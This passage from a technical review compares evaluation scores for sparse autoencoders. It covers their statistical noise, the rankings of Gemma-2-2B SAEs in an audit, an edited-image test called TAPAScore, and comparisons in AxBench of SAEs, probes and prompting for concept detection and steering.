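The version of one-feature probing with 113 datasets can detect differences about nine times smaller than the version with five can, and it also tunes its classifiers more carefully. TPP is far less sensitive. At its usual setting of N = 10, the average score is 0.025 and the threshold for detecting a difference is about 0.04, so two methods could differ by more than the average score through chance alone.

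Repeating the evaluation lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3 with three runs per SAE and about 1.5 with five. The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, but these values don't follow from its formula. The noise also differed by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so the thresholds are only rough guides.

They also leave out variation between training runs. The scores of two SAEs of the same type, trained from different random seeds, can differ more than the scores from two evaluations of the same SAE. A claim that one type is better than another therefore needs several training runs of each.

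### When the scores agree with each other

To see whether the measures agree, Chanin trained two sets of four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. One set was deliberately varied, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0s of 50 and 100. The other contained very similar Matryoshka SAEs, which differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes (one to four) each training step used.

The average rank correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.44 for the varied set and 0.08 for the similar one. Several measures are the same test at different settings, such as SCR with different values of N, so 0.44 may overstate how well separate tests agree.

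For the four similar SAEs, the rankings from probing with one feature and with ten features had a correlation of −0.4. This is weak evidence that the two measures rank the SAEs in opposite ways, because two unrelated rankings of four items would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower three times in eight. The safer conclusion is that these measures could not rank the similar SAEs.

Results from training each of the similar SAEs three times support this. On nine of 34 scores, a different SAE won in each round of training. The nine include one-feature probing on five datasets, and SCR and TPP at their usual settings. Choosing winners at random from the four SAEs would give roughly the same result, with three different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores.

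Another nine scores had the same winner all three times, whereas guessing would produce about two such scores. Reconstruction error was always better for the SAE trained with one nested size per step, while five-feature probing on 113 datasets was always better for the one trained with two. This is the best evidence in the audit that two usable scores can rank different SAEs first even when the SAEs are nearly alike.

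Some measures also score an SAE lower than an earlier version of itself. With N = 50 or more, TPP fell during training for all four of the varied SAEs. SCR with N = 10 fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin infers from such declines that an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. However, the slopes exclude the first 100 million tokens of training, so they show only that training after that point lowered the score, which is still a problem for a measure of quality.

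Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each feature fired as before but added the wrong direction to the rebuilt activation. The causal editing score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290, but five-feature probing barely changed (0.858 before and 0.857 after) and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. Any score that depends only on when features fire, including F1, IoU and AUROC, is the same for both SAEs, even though the shuffled one is much worse for changing the model's behaviour.

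### A test with edited images

A feature can match a concept's labels because it detects something that usually occurs alongside the concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a feature matched to "sports ball". The four images that activate it most strongly all show tennis, but one has no visible ball. To catch such cases, they use pairs of images that differ in one attribute.

An image-editing model made the pairs. It changes one attribute in each bird photograph, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and leaves the rest of the bird, its pose and the background unchanged. It removes every object of one kind from each everyday scene. After automatic and manual checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. People checked every scene pair but only the suspicious bird pairs, and a blind recheck suggests that up to about 10% of the bird pairs they didn't check are faulty.

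The test starts from the features already matched to each attribute on the original photographs, either one feature or a group found by Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. Let z_i be 1 if feature i fires on the original image and 0 if not, and let ẑ_i be the same for the edited image. For each pair, calculate

δ_add = max ẑ_i − max z_i, over the features matched to the added attribute

δ_rem = max ẑ_i − max z_i, over the features matched to the removed attribute

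The maximum is 1 if any feature in the group fires. So δ is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

TAPAScore = (average of δ_add) − (average of δ_rem)

Suppose 100 birds change from a solid breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on for 60 of them and off for 5, so the average δ_add is 0.55. The "solid" group switches off for 40 and on for 10, so the average δ_rem is −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.85. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where objects are only removed, so scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

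The result depends on which edits the test contains. In the running example, the best match for "cat" is feature A, which fires on every animal except dogs. Rewriting a dog text to be about a cat would switch A on and the dog feature B off, which gives a perfect score of 2. If the original text were about a rabbit, A would fire both before and after the edit, and δ_add would be 0. An edited-image test that included only dog-to-cat changes would not reveal that A also fires on other animals.

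### How the best dictionary size changes

Klotz and colleagues compared six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096. The table gives their results for SAEs trained on activations of the image model CLIP, using groups of up to three features for matching. The matching scores are adjusted by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE.

| Images | SAE type | Matching score | TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Closely follows the matching score |
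| Birds | Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Closely follows the matching score |
| Birds | TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Birds | JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly level |
| Scenes | BatchTopK and TopK | Rises, then levels off around 512 to 1,024 | Falls at larger sizes |
| Scenes | JumpReLU | Rises, then levels off around 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Scenes | Matryoshka | Stable or rising at large sizes | Best at 2,048 |

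The clearest reversal is for TopK on the birds, where a researcher would choose one of the largest dictionaries by matching score but one of the smaller ones by TAPAScore. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the larger TopK dictionaries match the labels better without encoding the attributes themselves, possibly because birds of one species share many attributes. A large dictionary has room for features that detect particular species, and these could match an attribute well but would not respond when only that attribute changes.

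Changing only the matching rule can also reverse whether a larger or smaller dictionary scores better. For JumpReLU SAEs on the bird data, the group score rises as dictionary size increases from 256, while the score for one feature per attribute slowly declines.

The reversal is weaker with DINOv2, a different image model. The TAPAScore of TopK SAEs on birds still peaks at dictionary sizes of 256 to 512, but the groups' scores drop less at larger sizes. Matryoshka SAEs reach their best TAPAScore at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues' recommendation to use moderate dictionary sizes therefore fits CLIP better than DINOv2.

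Across all combinations of SAE type and dictionary size, the matching score correlated positively with the TAPAScore on the bird images for every matching rule, most strongly for groups selected with F0.5. On the everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single features, so a high matching score there does not indicate that an SAE will pass the edited-image test.

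The scores agree better on how many features should be active. With 1,024 features in a TopK SAE, the matching score on birds was highest with 16 or 32 active features per image, and the TAPAScore was highest with 16. On scenes, the matching score was stable up to 32 active features, and the TAPAScore was highest at 32.

Klotz and colleagues also compared their method with a matching method that uses activation sizes. On the scenes, the two had close matching scores at small and moderate dictionary sizes, but their own method clearly led on the TAPAScore. The choice of score changed the gap between the methods more than their order. The TAPAScore may favour their method, though, because like their method, it ignores activation sizes.

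To check the TAPAScore, one can count how often groups change when their attribute was not edited. They did so in 12% of cases on the scenes and 21% on the birds, which Klotz and colleagues call low. Random changes in both directions would largely cancel out in the TAPAScore, so they are unlikely to explain the high scores. But 21% is still a lot for a test that is supposed to change only one attribute.

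### SAEs against probes and simpler methods

The comparisons so far were between SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model, which means making its output express a concept. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The texts without the concept included hard cases, such as ones that used a related word in a different sense.

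The table gives averages over the four layers. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
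| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The existing descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public database where a language model has labeled the features. Choosing the feature by its AUROC on 144 labeled examples instead raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, and its rank from ninth to fifth of 12 methods. That gain is about seven times the gap between the best and the seventh-best method. Poor descriptions therefore caused much of the SAE's low score, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Even so, the chosen feature barely beat a classifier that uses only word counts.

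Better detection did not lead to better steering. Features chosen by AUROC steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and linear probes ranked second on detection but second to last on steering. The best method also differed between the two tasks, so a detection score shouldn't be used to choose a method for controlling a model.

Wu and colleagues also calculated F1 on test sets where either 50% or about 1% of the texts had the concept. The order of the methods did not change substantially between the two, although two of the weaker methods scored much lower when the concept was rare. SAEs did poorly in both. This comparison shows the effect of how common the concept is, not the effect of switching from AUROC to F1. They report the F1 scores only in a graph, so it is hard to tell whether methods with close scores, such as the top three on AUROC, would swap places under F1.

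Other studies also found that supervised probes beat SAEs at detection. On the bird images, every type of SAE scored well below linear probes on the F1 matching score used by Klotz and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose study was the basis for the test with 113 datasets, compared probes that use a few SAE features with ordinary logistic regression. According to Chanin, the SAE probes did worse when data was scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data.

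Probes therefore seem to have an advantage under both F1 and AUROC, though on different data, and the size of that advantage varies widely. A side-by-side ranking of the same SAEs and probes by AUROC, F1 and accuracy is still missing. The test with 113 datasets reports all three metrics, so it is a good place to look for one, but Chanin's audit gives results only for accuracy.

### Choosing features by a stricter F1

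A more recent study suggests that the score used to choose features does matter for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled SAE features using Stack Exchange posts, which users tag by topic. They counted a feature as firing on a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and chose the threshold that gave the best score.

The score was a calibrated F1, which estimates what F1 would be if every concept were equally common. It multiplies the false positives by a constant:

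calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the real share of inputs with the concept and π₀ is the share to assume. Jørgensen and Hansen found that π₀ = 0.001 worked far better than 0.5. Feature A shows how much this matters:

| Feature and concept | Ordinary F1 | π₀ = 0.5 | π₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cat | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| A, animal | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

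With π₀ = 0.5, "cat" is the highest-scoring label for A, as it is under AUROC. With π₀ = 0.001, false alarms on other animals count about 20 times as much as in ordinary F1, so "animal" scores much higher than "cat".

Features chosen this way steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few weights and scored about 0.6 in AxBench, but prompting worked better. This result contrasts with AxBench, but the two studies differ in much more than the score used to choose features. Wu and colleagues had to steer towards concepts fixed in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 most promising pairs of feature and label from each forum, tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, and filtered out features with little effect on the model's output.

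The new labels were also simpler, which helped both prompting and SAEs. To test the choice of features separately from the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the original Neuronpedia descriptions. The features they had chosen still steered better than random ones, even without the filter for effect on the output, so the choice of features helps by itself. The study doesn't compare calibrated F1 with AUROC, so it remains open whether F1 is better for choosing features.

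### Neuron labels and clustering indices

Some methods for labelling neurons in image models choose the concept with the highest IoU, and others choose the one with the highest AUROC, so comparing them on either score favours the methods that use it to choose labels. For feature A, for example, "animal" would score highest on IoU and "cat" on AUROC.

A fair comparison of labeling methods would use neurons whose concept is known. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to compare scores, and their results suggest that AUROC-based labels would do worse for rare concepts. This evidence is indirect because they did not compare complete labeling methods.

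There is even less evidence for purity, ARI and NMI. SAEBench, Chanin's audit, AxBench and the image study by Klotz and colleagues all leave them out, so they cannot show whether a clustering index would change the order of real SAEs. Purity would probably favour large dictionaries, but how much this would matter in practice is unknown. The bird photographs would be a convenient test because each shows one species, which gives the single label per input that these indices need, and the same SAEs already have matching scores and TAPAScores for comparison.
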